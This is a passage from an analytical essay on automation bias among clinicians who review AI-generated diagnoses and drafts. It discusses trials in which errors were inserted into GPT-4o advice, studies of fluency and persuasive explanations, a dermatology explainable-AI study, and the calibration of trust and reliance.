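Automation bias can lead a reviewer to make errors of commission, in which she acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the system did not prompt her to.

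*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes an error of commission. Clinicians accepted a quarter of the electrocardiogram readings in which a machine had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. An error of omission would be missing a real atrial fibrillation because the machine had printed "normal" at the top of the page.

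Errors of omission and commission are the reviewer's errors, and they don't correspond neatly to the faults in a draft. Suppose a scribe adds "no drug allergies" to a note when nobody discussed allergies. A clinician who relies on that sentence and never asks the patient makes an error of omission. If a draft leaves out a patient's kidney disease, she could make an error of commission by prescribing a drug that the draft recommends but his kidneys can't clear.

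A clinician may make a commission error because she never looks at the heart tracing, or because she looks at it and sees the irregular rhythm that the machine's label led her to expect. Showing the tracing more prominently would help only in the first case.

### One wrong diagnosis, four explanations

A physician can follow wrong advice from an AI without showing automation bias. Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department breathless and slightly feverish. She has a blood clot in her lungs, and the triage nurse has recorded a swollen calf, where such clots often start. An AI suggests pneumonia and recommends antibiotics, and the physician diagnoses pneumonia.

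At least four things could explain why a reviewer misses an AI error: automation bias, complacency, anchoring and misinformation. In anchoring, the first answer a person sees, whatever its source, influences their later judgements. In misinformation, the reviewer reasons well from a false claim.

| Explanation | What went wrong | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | She accepted the AI's answer instead of looking for evidence, so she never opened the nurse's note | Present the same suggestion as a colleague's and see whether she searches more |
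| Complacency | The AI had been right about her last fifty patients, so she had stopped opening nurses' notes | Have the AI make an obvious mistake the day before |
| Anchoring | She read about the calf but, with pneumonia already in mind, put it down to an old injury | Show her the nurse's note before any diagnosis |
| Misinformation | The AI wrongly reported that the X-ray showed pneumonia, and she believed it | Show her the X-ray |

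The explanations can also combine. A physician who has become complacent about nurses' notes has less evidence against the next wrong suggestion, and if she accepts it, it can anchor how she reads the test results. Because the final diagnosis alone is consistent with all four explanations, researchers who want to tell them apart need to record what she looked at and when, or make changes like those in the table.

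### The Lahore trial

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether wrong advice from a language model would mislead physicians who had learned about its faults. They reported the trial, which ran from June to August 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

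Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, alongside ordinary reference sources. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for 22 randomly chosen physicians and inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the other 22. According to the trial's registry entry, LUMS's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were to be subtle but clinically significant, and detectable by trained doctors. The cases came in random order, and three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

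Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

The main score depends heavily on the leading diagnosis. Participants earned one point for each plausible diagnosis, correct finding or correct next step, but 18 points for the most accurate leading diagnosis and nine for a reasonable alternative. The plan that the team registered in April 2025, LUMS's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave only two points for the best leading diagnosis. A physician who reasoned carefully through the alternatives but chose the wrong one would therefore lose far more points under the final scheme.

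The averages probably understate how much the errors lowered scores on the cases that contained them. The registered plan compares scores case by case across all the vignettes, and half of the treatment group's cases contained no seeded error. If the treatment group did as well as the control group on those, it must have scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the control group. Scores also varied more in the treatment group (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), as one would expect if errors sharply lowered scores on some cases but not others. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all. If the errors did no harm to those who never consulted it, the loss among those who did would be about 33 points.

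Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias. Complacency that built up during the session is an unlikely cause, since six cases in random order leave little room for a long run of good advice, although physicians could have arrived already complacent. Anchoring is harder to exclude, because a physician who opened the recommendation early would have had its diagnosis in mind while reading the rest. Misinformation is also harder to exclude if some of the errors were false medical claims that physicians could not easily look up in the roughly 12 minutes they had per case.

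### What a group without AI would have shown

Everyone in the Lahore trial could consult AI advice. The difference between the groups therefore combines the help that good advice gave one group with the harm that bad advice did to the other:

score with right advice − score with wrong advice = (right − none) + (none − wrong),

where "none" is the score that similar physicians would have reached on the same cases without AI. Using the rough figures above for the three altered vignettes, 85% with right advice and 62% with wrong advice, the same 23-point gap could mean very different things.

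| Score without AI | Help from right advice | Harm from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 points | 23 points |
| 75% | 10 points | 13 points |
| 62% | 23 points | 0 points |
| 57% | 28 points | −5 points |

In the top row, physicians would have done well alone, and the AI's advice made them do worse. In the third, the cases were hard, and physicians with flawed advice only missed the help that good advice would have given. In the bottom row, even flawed advice was better than none. Flawed advice can help because a recommendation with the wrong leading diagnosis can still list useful alternatives and tests.

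Other trials don't show clearly which row is closest. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), described in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, which suggests a row near the top. But Qazi's team had earlier found a large benefit. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, they gave trained physicians in Pakistan up to six vignettes and 75 minutes, with or without GPT-4o. According to LUMS, the average score among the 58 physicians was 71% with the model and 43% without it.

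The table's bottom row applies that 28-point benefit to the later trial. This would put the no-AI score there at 57%, slightly below what physicians scored with flawed advice. The estimate is only a hint, because scores with GPT-4o were 71% in the earlier trial and about 85% in the later one, so the cases or the scoring must have differed. Still, it leaves open how much of the 14-point difference was harm from the errors and how much was the lack of correct advice.

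Wrong advice has done harm in studies that also measured how people performed without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, obtained their baseline differently. They asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise their own.

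Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts also make it possible to work out what happened in the 92 cases (out of 736) where the model was wrong. Physicians working alone had answered 48 of those correctly, and after seeing the model's answer they were correct in 31. They therefore gave 61 wrong final answers, but 44 of these had been wrong before they saw any advice. Without the first answers, it would have been easy to blame the model for all 61. With them, the number falls to 17. (The other six abandoned answers came in cases where the model was right, so following its advice can't explain them.)

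Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that people who see a question a second time may change their answers even without advice. A separate no-AI group would avoid this weakness in the method.

A trial in real clinics provides some evidence against wholesale copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier did little better than chance at telling apart the notes of physicians who did and did not have help from a chatbot called PreA. The notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. If physicians had been pasting in the chatbot's assessments, the classifier should have detected it. It would probably have missed a physician who accepted one wrong diagnosis in fifty, because a wrong diagnosis looks much like a right one.

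### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman, Shimizu and co-authors object to calling such results automation bias. They argue that wrong information from a colleague would also mislead a physician, so a fall in accuracy after wrong advice doesn't show that people are especially susceptible to errors from machines. They add that whether a physician should defer to a source or scrutinise it depends on how well the physician and the source each perform.

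The Lahore trial cannot settle the first point because it had no third group that received the same flawed recommendations under the name of, say, a senior consultant. If that group's scores had fallen just as far, it would be wrong to attribute the fall to automation. The remedy might then change, because a course on the failings of language models would be of little use to physicians who believe any well-argued second opinion.

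The second point matters for the skin disease study, where the model was right in 87.5% of cases. The physicians would have scored about five points higher if they had copied all its answers. They would have lost the 31 correct answers that they kept despite wrong advice, but gained 61 that they failed to correct despite right advice. By that standard, the physicians as a group deferred to the model too little.

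A physician who knows an AI's average performance knows how often to defer to it, but she also needs to know when. In the earlier Lahore trial, GPT-4o alone outscored the physicians who used it, yet physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. A physician who defers unless she notices such a sign or detail could do better than the model alone.

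In the trial with seeded errors, some of the physicians' deference may have been a sensible response to what they knew about GPT-4o. Half of the recommendations in the treatment group were flawed, so heavy scrutiny was the right policy. But the physicians did not know the error rate, and anyone who had used the model on textbook cases would have expected it to be right much more often.

*Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises an essay in which Rodman and Zwaan propose a more practical standard. They would test whether a clinician and an AI together perform better than the clinician alone, which again requires a group without AI.

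### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to reduce the harm from wrong advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to evaluate six vignettes with or without a two-part cue. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which this time contained errors in three of the six vignettes for both groups.

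The first part of the cue told physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical benchmarks. The second rated each recommendation with a number and a coloured light. According to the protocol that LUMS registered, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each gave a confidence score for the recommendation. The light was red if the average score was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. Green was presumably rare, since it required a score of 100% from all three models.

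Physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval includes both a trivial benefit and a large one. The 14-point loss in the first trial came from comparing flawed advice with unaltered advice, while both groups in the second trial had flawed advice. The trials also used different versions of ChatGPT, so the results don't show that the cue recovered half of the loss.

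Qazi and colleagues call the coloured light a "selective-attention cue", which implies that it works by making physicians look harder at doubtful recommendations. It could also work by indicating which recommendations are wrong. Three other opinions are evidence of whether a recommendation is right, so a physician who rejected everything marked red without reading further might still have improved her score.

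Signal detection theory shows how much information alone could do. Suppose a physician's own sensitivity to errors, d′, is 1.5, and the light's is 1.0. If the two make independent mistakes and she combines them in the best way, her d′ becomes

√(1.5² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.8.

With false alarms on 10% of good recommendations, she would then catch about 70% of the errors instead of 59%, without examining any case more closely.

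The team intended the first part of the cue, the benchmark figure, to remind physicians that the model is fallible. But half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so any figure above 50% overstated their accuracy. If physicians took the figure literally, it may have made them less suspicious, and the light would have had to offset that. The treatment group saw both parts together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

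A version with randomly coloured lights would help to separate the effect of attention from that of information. Random colours carry no information, so any extra errors that physicians caught under a red light would have to come from closer checking. Researchers could also record whether physicians spent longer on the cases marked red, and whether they found the right diagnosis or only dropped the wrong one. Better rating models will make the light more useful if it works by informing physicians, but if it works by drawing their attention, it may stop working once they have seen a few hundred lights.

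### When not checking is reasonable

Complacency means checking less than a system's failures warrant, so the term needs some standard for how much checking they do warrant. A simple one is that a check pays if

P(error) × P(catching it) × loss > cost of the check,

where P(error) is the chance that the item is wrong, P(catching it) is the chance that the check would reveal the error, and the loss is the average harm that an uncaught error does.

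Suppose a clinician is reviewing an AI-drafted letter that says a patient had six sessions of physiotherapy, a low-stakes detail. Suppose also that such details are wrong 2% of the time, that checking the records would catch 80% of the errors, and that an uncaught error wastes five minutes of somebody's time later. The expected benefit of checking is 0.02 × 0.8 × 5 minutes, or about five seconds. If the check takes a minute, the clinician is right to skip it, even if the AI gets such details wrong 20% of the time.

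Now suppose the letter says that the patient has no drug allergies. The AI is more reliable here and is wrong only 0.5% of the time, and checking the pharmacy record would reveal 90% of the errors. Most uncaught errors would do no harm, because nobody would prescribe the drug in question, but a few could kill. If the clinician would give up 100 hours of work to prevent an average uncaught error, the benefit of checking is 0.005 × 0.9 × 6,000 minutes, or 27 minutes. A one-minute check is therefore worthwhile unless the AI makes fewer than one such error in about 5,400 letters.

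A clinician who skips both checks is therefore complacent about the allergy but sensible about the physiotherapy. Skipping the allergy check is complacent even if the allergy line turns out to be correct, because she could not have known that without checking.

The method of checking matters as much as the decision to check. If the clinician rereads the sentence about allergies without the record beside it, her chance of catching an error might be 2%. The expected benefit would then fall to 36 seconds, so even this high-stakes check would not be worth a minute of her time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This is consistent with the formula, because harder checks take longer and are less likely to succeed.

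A warning light can also change whether checking is worthwhile. If a red light meant a 40% chance of error, checking the number of physiotherapy sessions would take one minute and save 1.6 minutes on average.

The formula gives less reason for confidence that clinicians will do the check in practice, because the patient suffers most of the loss from a missed error while the clinician spends the time checking. Suppose an uncaught allergy error takes up an average of one hour of the clinician's time, mainly in dealing with complaints. The check then saves her about 16 seconds, so skipping it looks reasonable to her. Better attention would not change that, but a hospital could make the check quicker, for example by displaying the pharmacy record next to the draft.

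She also has to estimate P(error), and if she stops checking, she no longer finds the errors that would correct her estimate. Even occasional checks teach her very little. If she verified the allergy line in one letter out of ten, she would catch about one error per 2,200 letters, or one every 110 working days at 20 letters a day. A hospital that pooled the checks of 50 such clinicians would find one every two or three days.

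## Fluent wording and persuasive explanations

A clinician who seldom learns how often an AI is wrong has to judge its reliability by other signs, such as how well its text reads. People can mistake the ease of reading and understanding a statement, which psychologists call processing fluency, for a sign that the statement is true. Language models write smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so fluency is a plausible reason that reviewers miss the models' errors.

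### Why easy statements seem true

In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The average rating of statements that appeared every time rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether they were true or false, while the ratings of new statements did not rise. Repetition makes a sentence easier to read, but it could also make people think they have heard the claim from a second source. Reber and Schwarz avoided that problem in 1999 by changing only the colour of the print. People were slightly more likely to believe a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" when it stood out from the background. Rhyme has a similar effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found in 2000 that people thought "woes unite foes" a more accurate saying than "woes unite enemies", though less so after a warning to separate the wording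 from the claim.

Clinicians know more about medicine than most people know about Osorno, but knowledge does not seem to remove the effect. In experiments by Fazio and colleagues (2015), repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. An experiment by Song and Schwarz (2008) is closer to reviewing. They asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Nearly nine in ten failed to object that it was Noah when the typeface was clear, compared with about half when it was hard to read.

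That experiment was small, and related findings have not held up well. Hard-to-read type once appeared to help people solve trick arithmetic problems, but Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled 17 experiments in 2015 and found no benefit. Printing AI drafts in hard-to-read type is therefore unlikely to help reviewers much.

People who understand a subject tend to write about it more clearly than people who don't, so the clarity of a colleague's writing is some evidence of whether the content is right. Fluent writing from a language model is much weaker evidence, because the model can describe a drug the patient never took as smoothly as one she did.

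### Four meanings of "fluent"

When people call AI text fluent, they may mean that it is grammatical, that it sounds confident, that it is long and detailed, or that it gives reasons. Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, sprains her ankle, and an AI suggests ibuprofen, which would raise her risk of bleeding. That bad advice could have any of these features or none.

| Feature | Without it | With it |
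|---|---|---|
| Grammatical ease | For the pain ibuprofen is what she can be taking. | She can take ibuprofen for the pain. |
| Confident tone | She could perhaps take ibuprofen for the pain. | She should certainly take ibuprofen for the pain. |
| Length and detail | She can take ibuprofen for the pain. | She can take ibuprofen for the pain, as 400 mg tablets, three times a day with food. |
| Reasons | She can take ibuprofen for the pain. | She can take ibuprofen for the pain, because it also reduces swelling. |

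Strictly, only grammatical ease is processing fluency. Detail and reasons can make a text harder to read, but they could lead a reviewer to miss an error in other ways. A precise dose suggests that somebody has thought about the case. The remark about swelling is true, and a reviewer who confirms it may feel that she has checked the advice.

### Lay readers and low-accuracy answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how people without medical training judge AI answers. They took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians assessed the AI answers and rated 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

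In one experiment, 98 people tried to tell whether answers came from a doctor or an AI. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In another, 96 people each read ten questions and rated the answers without knowing their source. The table shows the share of answers they called valid and the average ratings out of 5.

| | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
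| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers, 5% of the high-accuracy ones and 19% of the doctors' answers. If a rejection counts as flagging an error, their sensitivity (d′) to the difference between high- and low-accuracy AI answers was only about 0.5. Their trust in low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly from their trust in doctors' answers.

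The "low accuracy" label was broad, though. The physicians could rate an AI answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", and one with three maybes and one yes fell into the low group even though nobody had called it wrong. So some of the readers' trust was probably less misplaced than it looks.

The experiment hints at which kind of fluency mattered. Length did not matter, since the three sets of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words, with no significant difference. Readers found the AI answers clearly easier to understand, although scores on a standard readability formula did not differ significantly. The formula counts syllables and words per sentence, so it misses typing errors, which were common in some of the doctors' replies. One, on taping fingers for American football, misspelled "circulation" and became ungrammatical halfway through. A confident tone is a less likely cause. When a patient asked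 whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 was less definite, replying that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed".

Smoother grammar therefore plausibly explains some of the preference, but the doctors' replies also differed in content. A reader may have marked down a reply because it didn't answer the question.

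In a small follow-up, Shekar and colleagues asked six physicians to rate both sets of answers without knowing the source. They rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally for accuracy and completeness. Three other physicians, who knew the source, rated the AI's answers lower. The similar ratings from the first group could mean that fluent wording doesn't sway physicians who judge a text on its merits. But if the AI's answers were worse, smooth writing may have raised their ratings to match the doctors'. Without an agreed standard for both sets of answers, the ratings can't show which explanation is right.

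### A dermatology AI that explains itself

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on persuasive explanations. In the part with lay people, 623 participants each looked at 12 photographs of moles and judged whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image-recognition model gave a verdict on each photograph, and was right for ten and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the verdict and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. GPT-4V was instructed to explain the image-recognition model's verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

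Overall, AI assistance raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of explanation.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

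The written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. In signal detection terms, going against the AI is a hit when the AI is wrong and a false alarm when it is right. Suppose participants' unaided accuracy was 70% on both kinds of photograph. With the verdict alone, they would go against the AI in 55.4% of the cases where it was wrong and 21.4% of those where it was right, which gives a d′ of 0.93. With the written explanation, the rates would be 48.9% and 16.6%, and d′ would be 0.94, but the response criterion would rise from 0.33 to 0.50. On these figures, the explanations made people less willing to go against the AI without much changing how well they could tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that a persuasive explanation could raise trust without improving discrimination.

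Whether that is harmful depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with the bare verdict, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, explanations would increase the number of correct answers whenever

4.8 × a > 6.5 × (1 − a),

where a is the AI's accuracy. That holds for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. It is an uncomfortable result for anyone who wants to ban persuasive explanations, although it counts a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm about a harmless mole.

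The evidence that written explanations had more effect than the verdict alone is also weaker than it appears in the table. After statistical adjustment, the difference was not significant when the verdict was right (p = 0.18) or when it was wrong (p = 0.11). A test of whether explanations widened the gap between right and wrong verdicts was significant (p = 0.03).

### Was it the fluency?

Xu and colleagues suggest that the written explanations worked because a fluent narrative in authoritative prose is easy to follow and creates an illusion of understanding. But in its published instructions, the team asked GPT-4V to give its reasons in bullet points that were as short as possible, which is hardly a narrative. The instructions also told the model to leave out any criteria it was unsure of, and the team acknowledges that this may well have produced a confident tone.

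The reasons GPT-4V gave could also explain the result. Before the task, participants had learned the ABCDE rule, a checklist for recognising melanoma that covers features such as asymmetry and an uneven border. GPT-4V was instructed to follow the same rule. When it wrote that one half of a harmless mole did not match the other, it was applying a test participants had just learned. A participant who accepted that argument was misled by a relevant reason, and might have been just as misled if it had been worded more clumsily.

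Lay people apparently responded to something other than an explanation's quality as a dermatologist would judge it. Three dermatologists rated how accurate and informative each explanation was. When the AI's verdict was right but the explanation was poor, lay people still gained about ten points more from the text than from equally poor heat maps or similar photographs. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Still, a weak reason may look good to someone who has only just learned the checklist.

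The experiment compared text with pictures, and no version gave the same reasons in awkward or hesitant language. Its results therefore cannot separate the effects of grammar, tone and the reasons given.

### Physicians and medical students

The same study gave 153 primary care physicians the much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph from hundreds of possibilities. Without AI, their leading diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI diagnoses did not significantly affect their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors.

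Physicians may have been more resilient than lay people, but accuracy is a poor measure of resilience here. Physicians who start at about 11.5% accuracy can lose at most 11.5 percentage points. More importantly, a physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy. Lay people had only two options and started near 70% accuracy, so following a wrong verdict usually turned a right answer into a wrong one. The difference between the groups therefore reflects their tasks as well as the people.

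To make a fairer comparison, the team gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called a participant deferential if the participant was correct only in cases where the AI was also correct. After adjustment, physicians were about 7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). Greater knowledge of skin disease was similarly associated with less deference.

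This measure has a flaw too. Suppose a physician ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each case right. If the AI was wrong in two cases, she would also get both wrong 78% of the time (0.885²), and any correct answers elsewhere would then make her count as deferential. A group that knows less dermatology will have more people misclassified this way, even if it trusts the AI no more. Experience may well protect reviewers (see the later discussion of expertise), but this comparison can't show whether experienced reviewers are harder to persuade or just know more skin diseases.

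The physicians' other results are hard to square with the idea that polished text wins experts over. Written explanations improved their accuracy the least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the verdict alone, though the difference was not significant. The explanations also seemed to bring their confidence closer in line with their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. If polished wording had made the physicians less careful, they should have been more confident in their mistakes.

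### When the AI answers first

Half the participants in each group gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's answer from the start. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, reports that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first were noticeably more likely to defer to it.

The statistics are less clear. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 points higher when the AI came first. After adjustment, the difference was 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 29, so it could be due to chance. Among physicians who saw only the verdict, order made almost no difference. Lay people were also more deferential when the AI came first, by 8.4 points on average, but this difference was not significant either. Neither group's final accuracy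 depended on the order. The abstract of the published version, listed in Stanford's *All Publications*, states only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

This experiment only weakly supports having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, a form of cognitive forcing, although Xu and colleagues call the result clear evidence for it. There may be other good reasons to use the procedure.

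### Do polished words mislead experts?

Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* that well-formed sentences make false output seem authoritative. People are more likely to miss nonsense when they don't know the subject, so the surest protection is already knowing the answer. They add that expertise doesn't guarantee protection, because professionals can also overestimate what they know.

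The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes fluent, assured language as a plausible reason why language models might worsen automation bias, but it found no direct test of whether they do. The trials in Lahore don't test this either. Physicians in both groups of the first trial could read GPT-4o's polished prose, so a difference in wording can't explain why one group did worse. Fluency may have made the errors harder to catch, but no group received the same errors in plain language for comparison.

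There is better evidence that explanations as a whole can sway experienced doctors. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) gave three doctors about 500 pairs of patients' complaints and diagnoses and asked whether each diagnosis was a valid hypothesis. The first time, each pair came with an explanation by GPT-3.5, which had been told to explain why the complaints matched the diagnosis. Later, the doctors judged nearly all of the same pairs without explanations.

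| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the diagnosis only with the explanation | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Accepted it only without the explanation | 11 | 17 | 7 |

All three doctors had between 9 and 40 years of experience, and all three agreed more often when they read an explanation. Inconsistency alone would not explain why their judgments changed mostly in one direction. However, they always saw the explained version first, so they may have become stricter over time. Greater agreement also does not necessarily mean that they missed more errors. The diagnoses came from real medical records, with no deliberately added errors, and an explanation may have reminded a doctor of a valid link between a symptom and a disease.

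Explanations can also help experts. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, by 2.8 points compared with the same kind of AI without explanations. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations in words and marked image regions increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses. More trust is harmless or even useful if accuracy rises with it. These results suggest that not every persuasive explanation is a threat, but like the other results, they concern whole explanations and not the quality of the prose.

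### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would show different clinicians the same error in different wording. Researchers could write 16 versions of each piece of bad advice, such as the ibuprofen example, one for every combination of smooth or clumsy grammar, confident or hesitant tone, short or detailed text, and a reason or no reason. Each clinician would judge many cases but see only one version of each. Clinicians would have to say what was wrong, so that objecting to the grammar would not count as catching the error.

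The experiment also needs correct advice, because clumsy wording might make clinicians flag everything. Researchers could provide it by keeping the text and changing the patient. All 16 versions would be acceptable for a woman with the same sprain who doesn't take warfarin or have any other reason to avoid ibuprofen. Researchers could then compare hits and false alarms on identical sentences. If smooth grammar reduced both, it would have made clinicians less willing to flag advice in general (a higher response criterion), as the written explanations seem to have done for lay people. If it reduced hits but left false alarms unchanged, it would have made errors harder to detect.

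Any added reasons should be true, since a false one would introduce a second error and the study would then test misinformation instead of persuasion. Clinicians should work without a tight time limit, because extra detail takes longer to read and the results for the detailed versions would otherwise also reflect haste. A separate group of readers should confirm that the clumsy versions are harder to read but don't sound less confident. Another group of clinicians should treat the same patients without AI, to show how many would have suggested ibuprofen anyway.

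A moderately sized experiment would be enough. Suppose clinicians catch 60% of the errors in clumsy prose and 50% in smooth prose. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 770 judgements, half for each kind of prose. If every clinician judged eight pieces of wrong advice, that would take about 100 clinicians, with some allowance for the similarity between one person's judgements. Because the advice would vary in all four features, the same 770 judgements would also test the effects of tone, detail and reasons. Researchers would need considerably more judgements to test whether the features reinforce each other, for instance whether a confident tone matters more when the advice includes a reason.

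Knowing which features of AI writing lead reviewers to miss errors would affect how developers design these systems. Developers can instruct a model to express doubt, leave out unnecessary detail or omit its reasons. If fluent grammar were the cause, they would have no similar fix, because clinicians probably wouldn't accept an AI scribe designed to write badly.

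## Trust, self-confidence and the order of judgement

A clinician can distrust an AI's writing, however smooth it is, and still sign a bad draft. Suppose she believes her AI scribe makes a serious error in one note out of five, but she has only ten minutes to sign 30 drafts. That leaves 20 seconds for each note, so she signs them all. She would report low trust in a survey, but the hospital's records would show that she accepted every draft.

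### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is a behaviour, such as signing a draft without checking it. They argue that beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a clinician with 30 drafts may intend to check them but not have time.

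People can also trust a system without relying on it. *Trust Us*, which compares the two most cited definitions of trust, proposes that people weigh trust against perceived risk when they decide whether to rely on something. A clinician may trust her scribe completely and still check every line about allergies, because a mistake there could kill a patient.

The distinction affects which remedies could work. A course on the failings of language models might lower a clinician's trust, but it won't give her more than 20 seconds per note. The distinction also affects how researchers measure trust. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes three approaches: questionnaires, bodily signals such as skin conductance, and behaviour, such as how often people agree with a system. A researcher who measured trust by agreement would conclude that the rushed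 clinician trusts her scribe, even if she agrees only because she has no time to check.

Attitudes towards AI do seem somewhat related to performance. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from people or from an AI, that was right only half the time. Among those given AI guidance, people with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. But this is a correlation among lay people, and liking AI in general is not the same as trusting a particular system.

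### Trust can match average reliability and still catch nothing

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's abilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of distrust, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

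A reviewer whose trust is well calibrated on average can still miss most errors. If an AI scribe gets 90% of drafts right and a clinician accepts 90% of them, her reliance matches the scribe's reliability. But if she chooses which drafts to reject at random, she accepts 90% of the errors, and her sensitivity (d′) is 0.

Lee and See therefore add two properties. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's ability changes. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. A clinician with high specificity might trust her AI scribe to record symptoms but not drug names, and become more careful after a software update.

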